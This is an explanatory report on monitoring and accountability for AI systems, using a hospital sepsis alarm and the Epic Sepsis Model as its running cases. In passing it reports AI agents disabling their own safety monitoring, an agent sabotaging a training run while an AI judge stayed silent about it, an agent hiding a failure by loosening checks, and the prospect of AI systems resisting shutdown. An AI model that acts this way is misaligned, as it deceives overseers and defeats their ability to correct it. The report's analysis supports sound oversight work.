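Nobody can read everything a busy system does, so operators often use a second program, called a monitor, to flag suspicious actions for them to review. If a system performs 100,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be correct. At two minutes each, the alerts take about 34 hours to review, which requires more than four full-time reviewers.

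The share of alerts that turn out to be correct is the monitor's positive predictive value, or PPV. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then:

PPV = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f, because there are so many harmless actions that could be wrongly flagged. For half of the alerts in the example to be correct at the same catch rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

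Published test results can therefore be very misleading about an operator's workload. *StepShield* (2026) reports on a monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour by AI agents, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alerts were correct on a test set in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, as in the example, about 0.17% of its alerts would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the general point that tests contain far more harmful cases than real use does, so a score that depends on the share of correct alerts is a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use.

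A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors that decided whether something an agent did was worth disclosing to its user. Monitors built on two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, raised false alarms in 12% to 88% of the cases that needed no disclosure, depending on the test and the method. Deciding what to disclose is a different and perhaps vaguer task than spotting harmful actions, but at a 12% rate the system in the example would generate about 12,000 false alerts a day.

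### What changing the threshold costs

Most monitors give each action a score, and the operator chooses the threshold score that triggers an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more harm. The table adds two other thresholds to the example, with invented but plausible catch and false-alarm rates.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts correct | Daily review time |
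|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 5% | 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% | 167 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | about 100 | 5.7% | 3.5 hours |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches three more harmful actions a day and takes 30 more hours of review, or 10 hours per extra action caught. If an hour of review costs $50, the move is worthwhile when a harmful action does more than $500 of damage. Moving from medium to low catches one more action for an extra 133 hours, which is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds about $6,700.

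These figures assume that the organisation has enough reviewers. A single reviewer can check 240 alerts in an eight-hour day. At the medium threshold, that is about a quarter of the alerts, and she finds about two harmful actions if she reviews them in the order they arrive. At the high threshold, she can review every alert in a morning and find all six harmful actions among them. With too few staff, the high threshold, though less sensitive, stops more harm. She could get a similar benefit at the medium threshold by reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first.

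*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that review capacity sets the threshold in practice. It also points out that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless actions, no threshold that flags anything can have a false-alarm rate below 1%. An operator who wants a lower rate would need a better monitor.

More alerts may also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes more likely to miss a dangerous action as her workload grows. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful actions among the 106 alerts at the high threshold, but only 60% among the 1,009 at the medium one. They would then stop 5.7 harmful actions a day at the high threshold and 5.4 at the medium one, and paying for more hours of review would not change this. These percentages are made up, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

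A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

All of these calculations assume that the monitor works. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), so operators must also verify that assumption.

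### The time condition

An operator who finds a failure can prevent the harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a fault stops the sepsis alarm from flagging anyone after midnight. The informatics team notices at nine in the morning, decides what to do by half past, and has the wards screening patients by hand at ten. The response takes ten hours, nine of them spent on detection. The Duke model predicts only four hours ahead, so for some patients the warning would have been useless long before the team arrived. Automatically notifying staff after an unusually long period without alerts might have saved most of the detection time, while a faster off switch would have made almost no difference.

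False alarms slow detection because an alert does no good until somebody opens it. At the medium threshold the monitor produces about 1,009 alerts a day, but with one reviewer always on duty, the organisation can get through only 720. By the end of the first day 289 alerts are waiting, so a new one will wait nearly ten hours, and the wait will be longer the next day.

Some actions leave an operator no time to intervene once they are taken. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, nobody can reliably get it back, so an operator who learns of it afterwards fails the time condition however quickly she responds. Somebody has to approve such actions beforehand, or the system has to delay them long enough for a person to cancel them.

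In other cases the operator cannot be the safeguard. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight* reports on a 2025 seminar where one group considered a remote operator responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles would refer critical situations to her, and she could change a route, call for help or put a vehicle into a safe state. The vehicle would make any decision that could not wait. If a child runs into the road, the vehicle has to respond without the operator, so it would be wrong to count her as protection against that accident.

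The group also asked whether a safe state always exists and whether the operator can always bring it about. Stopping a car is usually safe, but not on a railway crossing. Similarly, pausing a faulty sepsis alarm protects patients only if the staff have another way to detect sepsis.

Undoing an action can be harder than stopping it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring a system to an earlier state may not reverse effects outside it. A hospital can restore a deleted appointment list from a backup, but patients who have already received cancellations may not turn up. Frequent human checks limit how far such damage can spread. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, though ten steps are enough to send the cancellations.

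An organisation can test whether it meets the time condition by measuring how long its responses take, and Langer and colleagues include time to resolution among their proposed measures. But an average can hide responses that come too late. If a team usually stops a fault within ten minutes but takes two hours on one night in ten, and the harm is irreversible after one hour, the team will be too late on those nights.

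### Fading attention and skill

At the medium threshold, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert sees a real one about once every four hours. People are bad at this kind of work. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on the vigilance decrement, the tendency to miss a signal more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. Making the underlying system safer makes real alerts rarer, and so makes the reviewer's task harder.

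Operators can lose skill as well as attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983: the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness of the situation that they need when it fails. Staff who rely on an alarm to find sepsis get less practice at finding it themselves. When the alarm fails, they have to find cases without it, including some that even a practised doctor would find difficult.

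Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse. An agent may ask for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. Programmers who supervise coding agents become less familiar with the code and start to assume that it is correct if it passes the tests. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on tired people's approvals and so teach the agents to produce work that tired people approve.

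Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, or consists of programmers' own reports, rather than measurements of operators over several years. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to do it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the last three. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Feedback or practice could explain the improvement, and either would be encouraging.

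Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and planted errors. If a supervisor adds 20 known harmful actions to the day's 1,009 alerts, about one alert in 35 is for a harmful action instead of one in 112, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. Reviewing the added alerts takes 40 minutes. The supervisor also learns what share of harmful actions reviewers recognise, which she can't learn from real ones that everybody missed. The method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because reviewers might otherwise learn to spot the plants. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

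### Oversight as a job

A person with the right information and a working stop button can still misunderstand the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had graded students. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

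Most participants began by grading everything again and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon realised they couldn't finish and that the system was saving them no work. Several reported feeling bored, tired or useless. One participant looked for full marks that the AI should not have given, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found the work more satisfying because catching such an error would make a difference to the student.

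The participants then designed screens to make the job easier. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and provided only a button to finish the task. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them, so that the overseer would not slip back into grading. All the groups wanted ways to pick out the answers most worth checking, such as those just below the pass mark. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, which would help only if the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

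Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying and arrived at twelve considerations for designers. These include whether the work is varied, whether the overseer understands her role and can see the effect of her work, how much freedom she has over her methods, and whether the workload is manageable. Some of the considerations conflict. For example, a friendly, human-like AI character might make the work less lonely but also make the overseer less critical of its output.

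The study didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, so it can't show that a more satisfying job leads to better oversight. It also had only twelve people doing a 20-minute task, so it can't show what the work is like after a year. But the study does suggest that "check the AI" is a poor job description. Experienced graders who were given 82 answers and no further guidance did the job they already knew. A hospital that gives its informatics team a dashboard and asks it to monitor the sepsis alarm should expect something similar, unless it also tells the team which failures to look for, how much time to spend on them and when the team may switch the alarm off without asking anyone.

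## What a decision-maker must know to answer for a system

The executive who approved the sepsis alarm may never see an alert or open the informatics team's dashboard, but she has to answer for the alarm if it fails. She is justified in depending on it only if she meets the accountable decision-maker's trust condition: she must know the residual risk (the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place), have evidence that the safeguards work, and have the authority to stop the hospital from using the alarm.

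### Accountability, cause, liability and blame

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. These range from a fine to an uncomfortable appearance in front of television cameras. An actor need not face consequences in every case, but Bovens argues that one who never could is only supplying information. He also distinguishes transparency from accountability. A hospital that publishes its alarm's error rate is being transparent, but publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to read the figures or entitle anyone to demand an explanation.

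People can be accountable for failures they did not cause. Suppose an engineer at the vendor makes a mistake that suppresses some alerts, and a patient dies. A court may hold the hospital liable for compensation. The family may blame the nurse, who was on the ward and received no alert. The executive has to explain to an inquiry why the hospital bought the alarm and how it checked that the alarm was working. If she explains this well, the inquiry may conclude that she did nothing wrong, so she can be accountable without being at fault.

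Forums often struggle to find the right person to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A decision passes through several committees, and some of their members leave before anyone can tell that it was a bad one. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any member, or each person according to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option by far the fairest, but it requires outsiders to reconstruct who did what. With an AI system, they must trace the contributions of the vendor's staff as well as the hospital's. A signed record of who approved the alarm, for which patients and on what evidence would make the reconstruction easier.

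### Why the AI system cannot answer for itself

An executive who employs a human operator can rely partly on the operator's wish to keep their job. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that nothing equivalent restrains an AI system. When the system acts badly, the consequences fall only on the people and institutions around it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but it had no career or professional standing to protect when it chose the action. DeBardeleben calls this accountability asymmetry.

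He gives the example of an AI agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, but this would hide the problem the scientists needed to see. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that she may personally face consequences. Developers can train the agent not to take the shortcut, and a monitor can block the attempt, but the agent has no stake of its own in the outcome.

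DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that we don't hold autopilots or medical devices accountable either, and that holding their makers and users liable seems to work. But he argues that liability settles who pays after a failure, while something else has to stop the bad action beforehand. The two positions overlap, because a firm that expects to pay has a reason to install the controls he wants. He thinks future systems could in principle care about their own survival or reputation, and so respond to penalties, but warns that such systems might resist shutdown or conceal their defects.

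DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much the fear of consequences improves human work, and he grants that it is often weak. A well-trained system without that fear could still behave better than a frightened employee. Lacking the fear doesn't necessarily make AI systems less reliable than people, but it means the executive cannot count on one familiar source of reliability, so she needs better evidence about the others.

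### Whether firms name an accountable person

If consequences can fall only on people, a specific person has to answer for the system. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Of these executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked which role was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, came from only 17%.

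That figure means that there is no usual choice for the job, though the other 83% may still name someone, since different firms may sensibly give it to different people. Even if a board has general responsibility for AI risk, it may be unclear who has to explain a particular agent's failure. Only 37% of the executives said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in its AI governance. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

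Asana, which sells software for managing work, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, and a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites this alongside a 2025 report from Wharton, the American business school, in which a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. The two problems can occur separately. A firm with no chief AI officer may still name an accountable person for each system. If a firm has a chief AI officer but has never told its staff, warnings are unlikely to reach the person who could act on them.

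### Residual risk, safeguards and authority

Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year. The alarm misses 200 of them, and nurses on their rounds find 150 of those 200. The residual risk is 50 missed patients a year. An executive who knows only that the alarm catches 80% of cases cannot work out that number.

She also needs to know what would happen without the alarm. If the staff alone would miss 120 patients, the alarm is worth having even though 50 are still missed with it. If they would miss only 40, the hospital is worse off with the alarm. That could happen if nurses look less carefully once they have an alarm to rely on.

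The figure of 50 depends on nurses finding 150 of the patients the alarm misses. That number may be out of date if it was measured before the alarm arrived, when nurses had nothing else to rely on. If they now find only 80, the hospital misses 120. A written policy that tells nurses to keep looking is evidence that the safeguard exists, but to learn whether it works, the hospital has to check the records of patients the alarm missed and count how many the nurses found in time.

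An executive who knows all this may still be unable to act on it, perhaps because only the hospital's parent company can suspend the contract. In that case she can warn people but can't prevent the harm, and she should say so in writing before she agrees to answer for the alarm.

### When nobody told the executive

After a failure, executives often say that nobody told them about the problem. Whether this is a good excuse depends on why nobody did.

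A forum can always ask an executive what she knew, but if she knew nothing, whether it should judge her harshly depends on why she didn't know. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he has not read the journal article that warned of it. If we blame him, we are blaming him for his earlier failure to read the article. By the same reasoning, the executive is not to blame for a defect that no sensible test would have revealed, but she is to blame if she never arranged for anyone to test the alarm or to bring her bad news.

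A stricter view holds the person at the top answerable for everything the department does, as the British doctrine of ministerial responsibility traditionally has. This gives those in charge a strong reason to find out what is happening, whereas accepting ignorance as an excuse rewards them for not asking. But Bovens points out that this can lead to punishment out of proportion to what people did. An executive who expects to be punished for bad luck may also refuse a useful system. Judging her by the arrangements she made avoids both problems.

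The decision-maker needs to commission an audit only if it would prevent more harm, on average, than it costs. The same rule applies to a user deciding whether to check an output. Suppose the alarm has a 20% chance each year of developing a serious hidden fault, an annual audit would find the fault half the time, and finding it would prevent $1 million of harm. The audit would then prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000 of harm a year. If it costs $50,000 and she declines it, she can't later claim that she had no way of knowing about the fault. If it costs $500,000, she can reasonably justify declining it.

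### "Reasonable steps" in British finance

British financial regulation takes roughly this approach. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), it aims to protect consumers and markets by holding individuals accountable. One of its conduct rules requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulation.

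Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank's move to a new IT platform in April 2018 went badly wrong and disrupted customers' banking. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, found that he was responsible for TSB's relationship with its main IT supplier, SABIS. He breached the regulator's rule by not obtaining the assurances he needed that SABIS was ready, although, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, he had once been its chief executive. Scottish Financial Review's *Former TSB boss fined £81,000 over IT meltdown* (2023) reports that the regulator fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. Regulators also fined the bank, but that did not excuse Abarca.

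In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI. The FCA replied on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA says managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and seek information and expertise where they need it. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and when problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or to challenge decisions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day (the operator, in this report's terms)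 and who is ultimately accountable for using them (the accountable decision-maker).

The publication creates no new requirements, and David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because a manager told to take reasonable steps to understand a model still does not know how much testing is enough. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, had already suggested looking to earlier enforcement cases about IT systems for part of the answer. If the TSB case is a guide, a manager who buys a model should have evidence beyond the vendor's word that it works in her own firm. Many managers are in this position. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, described in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), third parties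 supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.

In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory duties when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

### The Delaware duty to have a reporting system

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and then to respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors and two executives of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after listeria in its products killed three people. According to his complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Managers had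 received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes recorded only favourable news. Blue Bell replied that it had complied with food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because complying with regulations doesn't show that the board had any way of monitoring safety itself.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning about the aircraft.

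Both rulings came before trial, so the judges assumed that the allegations were true, and both cases later settled. The Delaware standard is much more lenient than the British one. Delaware directors are liable only for bad faith, so a board that sincerely sets up a mediocre reporting system will usually avoid liability, while a British manager whose steps were sincere but unreasonable may not. But under both standards, ignorance is a poor defence for someone who made no arrangements to stay informed. A company that sells AI diagnoses would therefore be wise to make sure its board hears bad news about them as well as good.

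### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a vendor tells the executive that its system has completed 3,000 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So the executive can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 100 failures in 100,000 uses. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so the vendor would need about 300,000 such trials to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 uses.

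The 100 failures are an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the system may never fail. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. Whether 100 failures would be acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and how often people fail at the same task.

The limit also assumes that testers notice every failure. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found and fixed only about 40% of silent defects, and testers who did no better would miss most failures. The executive also learns little more from repeated trials of nearly the same case than from one trial.

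| What happened in the 3,000 clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures allowed in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials, and testers noticed every failure | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Independent trials, but testers notice only 40% of failures | 2.5 in 1,000 | 250 |
| 300 different cases, each tried ten times with the same result every time | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The executive must decide which patients to use the system for, and the trials put a looser upper limit on the failure rate for small groups. If one patient in twenty is an unusual case, and the trials reflect that, only 150 of the 3,000 trials involve unusual cases. Zero failures in 150 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2% in that group.

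### Failures that come together

Two systems can have the same average failure rate and pose very different risks. Suppose a hospital group uses a system 1,000 times a day. If failures are independent and occur once in 1,000 uses, staff handle about one a day. If the system instead works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a faulty update makes every use fail, the average is still one failure a day. But on that day 1,000 patients are at risk at once, and there may not be enough staff to check them all by hand.

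Testing is also much worse at revealing a shared fault. If the vendor runs 3,000 trials over three days, a system with independent failures at this rate has a 5% chance of showing no failures. The system with the shared fault has a 99.7% chance, because the bad day will probably not be one of those three.

Safeguards can also fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% get past both. DeBardeleben warns that AI models trained on similar data by similar methods are likely to share weaknesses. He cites simulated experiments by the AI developer Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and did not report the sabotage, because it also opposed the training. An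 executive who has paid for two monitors should therefore ask how often both missed the same harmful action in testing.

The decision-maker should also ask how many people a fault could affect before somebody stopped it. If a system is used 1,000 times a day and its operator takes two days to notice a fault, that fault could affect about 2,000 people.

### Safety cases

An executive cannot read every test result and incident report, so she needs somebody to organise the evidence into an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) discusses how developers of the most advanced AI models could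 use them.

A safety case for the sepsis alarm might begin with the claim that it is safe enough for adults in this hospital's emergency department. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the alarm catches enough cases, that nurses respond to its alerts, that the informatics team would notice a fault within hours, and that the wards can screen patients by hand if it stops. The author would attach the evidence for each claim and list the assumptions behind it, such as laboratory results arriving in a known format. The executive can see which claims matter most and which have the weakest support. If the format changes, she knows which part of the argument to reconsider.

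The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson has made this criticism, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod illustrates it. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old, but it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades.

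An executive who wants to approve a system and pays for its safety case is likely to get an encouraging one. She could also pay someone who gains nothing from the approval to write the strongest case against it, and read that case first.

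## Why the same evidence can satisfy one group and mislead another

If a hospital gives the nurse, the informatics team and the executive the same report on their sepsis alarm, and keeps it short enough for all of them to read, it will probably leave out something that one of them needs. They make different decisions, and what counts as enough evidence depends on the decision.

### Testing the premises

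People in a hospital can face different decisions even though they all want fewer patients to die of sepsis. The nurse has to decide whether to walk to a bedside, and nothing in the vendor's contract bears on that. The decisions are less separate in a small clinic, where one doctor might buy the alarm, oversee it and answer its alerts. She still makes three decisions, but she can use what she learns from one in the next.

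Evidence is sufficient for a decision when more of it would be unlikely to change what the person should do. Suppose one sepsis alert in eight is correct. That may be all a nurse needs to know, because a quick look at the patient is worthwhile if untreated sepsis is much worse than a wasted walk. The same figure is of little use to the informatics team, because an alarm could have that share of correct alerts whether it finds nearly every septic patient or hardly any.

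A single fact can be enough for every group when a system is very bad. If a sepsis alarm gave septic patients no higher scores than anyone else, the nurse would have enough reason to ignore it, the team to switch it off and the executive to cancel the contract. But when a system is good enough for some purposes and not for others, one fact will rarely be enough for all three.

Limited time doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a short report could contain one figure for each reader. The abstract of a well-known study of a sepsis alarm roughly does this, if readers are willing to do some arithmetic. But each reader could also pick a figure that misleads her.

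### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Hundreds of hospitals used the sepsis model that came with Epic Systems' electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

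Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It found 33% of the septic patients and missed the other 1,709, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, that comes to:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

(Because of rounding, some rows and columns are off by one.)

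### The nurse's reading

A nurse who answers alerts sees only the patients in the top row. For each septic patient she finds, she visits about seven who don't have sepsis. Many of the correct alerts also come too late to help her. Of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, only 183 (about 5 per 1,000 stays) had not received antibiotics promptly. She would have to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

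She could reasonably conclude that most of the alarms are false. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. But the top row doesn't show her how often the alarm fails to sound when it should. She would be wrong to take the absence of an alert as reassurance, because patients without one still had about a 5% chance of sepsis, compared with 7% for patients in general.

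### The monitoring team's reading

An informatics team needs both rows. Each day in the Michigan data, the model flagged about 22 patients and missed about five who had sepsis. If assessing each flagged patient takes ten minutes, staff spend nearly four hours a day on the alerts.

The dashboard automatically shows alerts, but not the septic patients who never triggered one. A team that doesn't search past records for those patients will see the workload problem and overlook the safety problem. It might then raise the alert threshold and miss even more septic patients.

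### The executive's reading

An executive choosing a product is likely to see one number, the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Fierce Healthcare reports that documentation and other data from Epic, the developer, put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

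Readers can easily mistake the AUC for the share of patients the model gets right, as Tech Brew (2021) did when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". At the threshold in the study, the model was right for about 80% of patients, correctly flagging 22 per 1,000 and correctly leaving 774 unflagged. That figure is not very informative, because an alarm that never went off would have been right for 93%. The share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis was 95%, which is hardly more informative.

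So a salesperson could truthfully describe the same results as 95% and a critic as 12%, but neither number would show the executive whether patients do better with the alarm than without it. The figure of 183 comes closest, because it counts the patients the alarm might have helped.

### Why the developer's score was higher

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing records to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh said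 that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients or health systems.

The developer's score therefore measured something the nurse doesn't need to know. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, an alert is of little use at the bedside, though it may count as a success in the test. Michigan researchers later used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and found the model no more accurate than a coin toss (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). That result comes close to being enough evidence about the original model for every group.

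### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic said each health system has to set thresholds "for each type of user".

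Epic was right about the principle, because a team with time to assess patients can tolerate more false alerts than a busy nurse can. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, sends the highest-risk alerts from another Epic model straight to rapid response teams. After the rollout, the death rate among high-risk patients there fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review, though this doesn't prove that the alerts caused the fall.

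A different threshold could not have fixed the sepsis model. The AUC measures performance across every possible threshold, so changing the threshold does not change it. The low threshold in the study produced many false alarms and still missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more.

Epic also described the 183 patients as people clinicians might otherwise have missed, whereas the researchers took the same number as a sign that the model added little. Epic's reading is plausible. At ten minutes per assessment, finding one of these patients would take a little over six hours of staff time. That may be worthwhile if sepsis is treated sooner, depending on how much sooner and what else the staff would have done with the time.

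### Would a complete shared record do?

Epic also disputed that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures on its website. This suggests an objection to the whole argument. Perhaps nobody needs separate reports, and a hospital should put everything in one record and let people look up what they need.

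A complete record helps only people who can find the right part of it in time. A formula on a website that a nurse has never visited does not inform her when she answers an alert.

The record may also lack the fact that matters. Epic's customers could have read every accuracy figure on the website without learning that the model would miss two thirds of septic patients in Michigan, because nobody knew this until researchers tested the model there. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the study argued that health systems should pay for data scientists who can do such tests.

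An AI assistant could search the record and answer each person's question, which would work quite well for people who know what to ask. But an executive who asked how accurate the alarm is would probably still get the AUC. The assistant would also, in effect, write a separate report for each reader, so using one wouldn't show that a single report can serve everyone.

The objection is right that everybody's information should come from the same source. If the nurse's figure and the executive's figure come from different tests, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between them is about the alarm or the tests. The shared record is worth having, provided somebody uses it to prepare a separate view for each role.

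### The revised model

The 2021 figures come from a version of the model that Epic has since replaced. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, before the study came out. It released that version in 2022 with a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now train the model on their own patients' data. When a recent meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

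The revised model is better than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model found 60% of septic patients.

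| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
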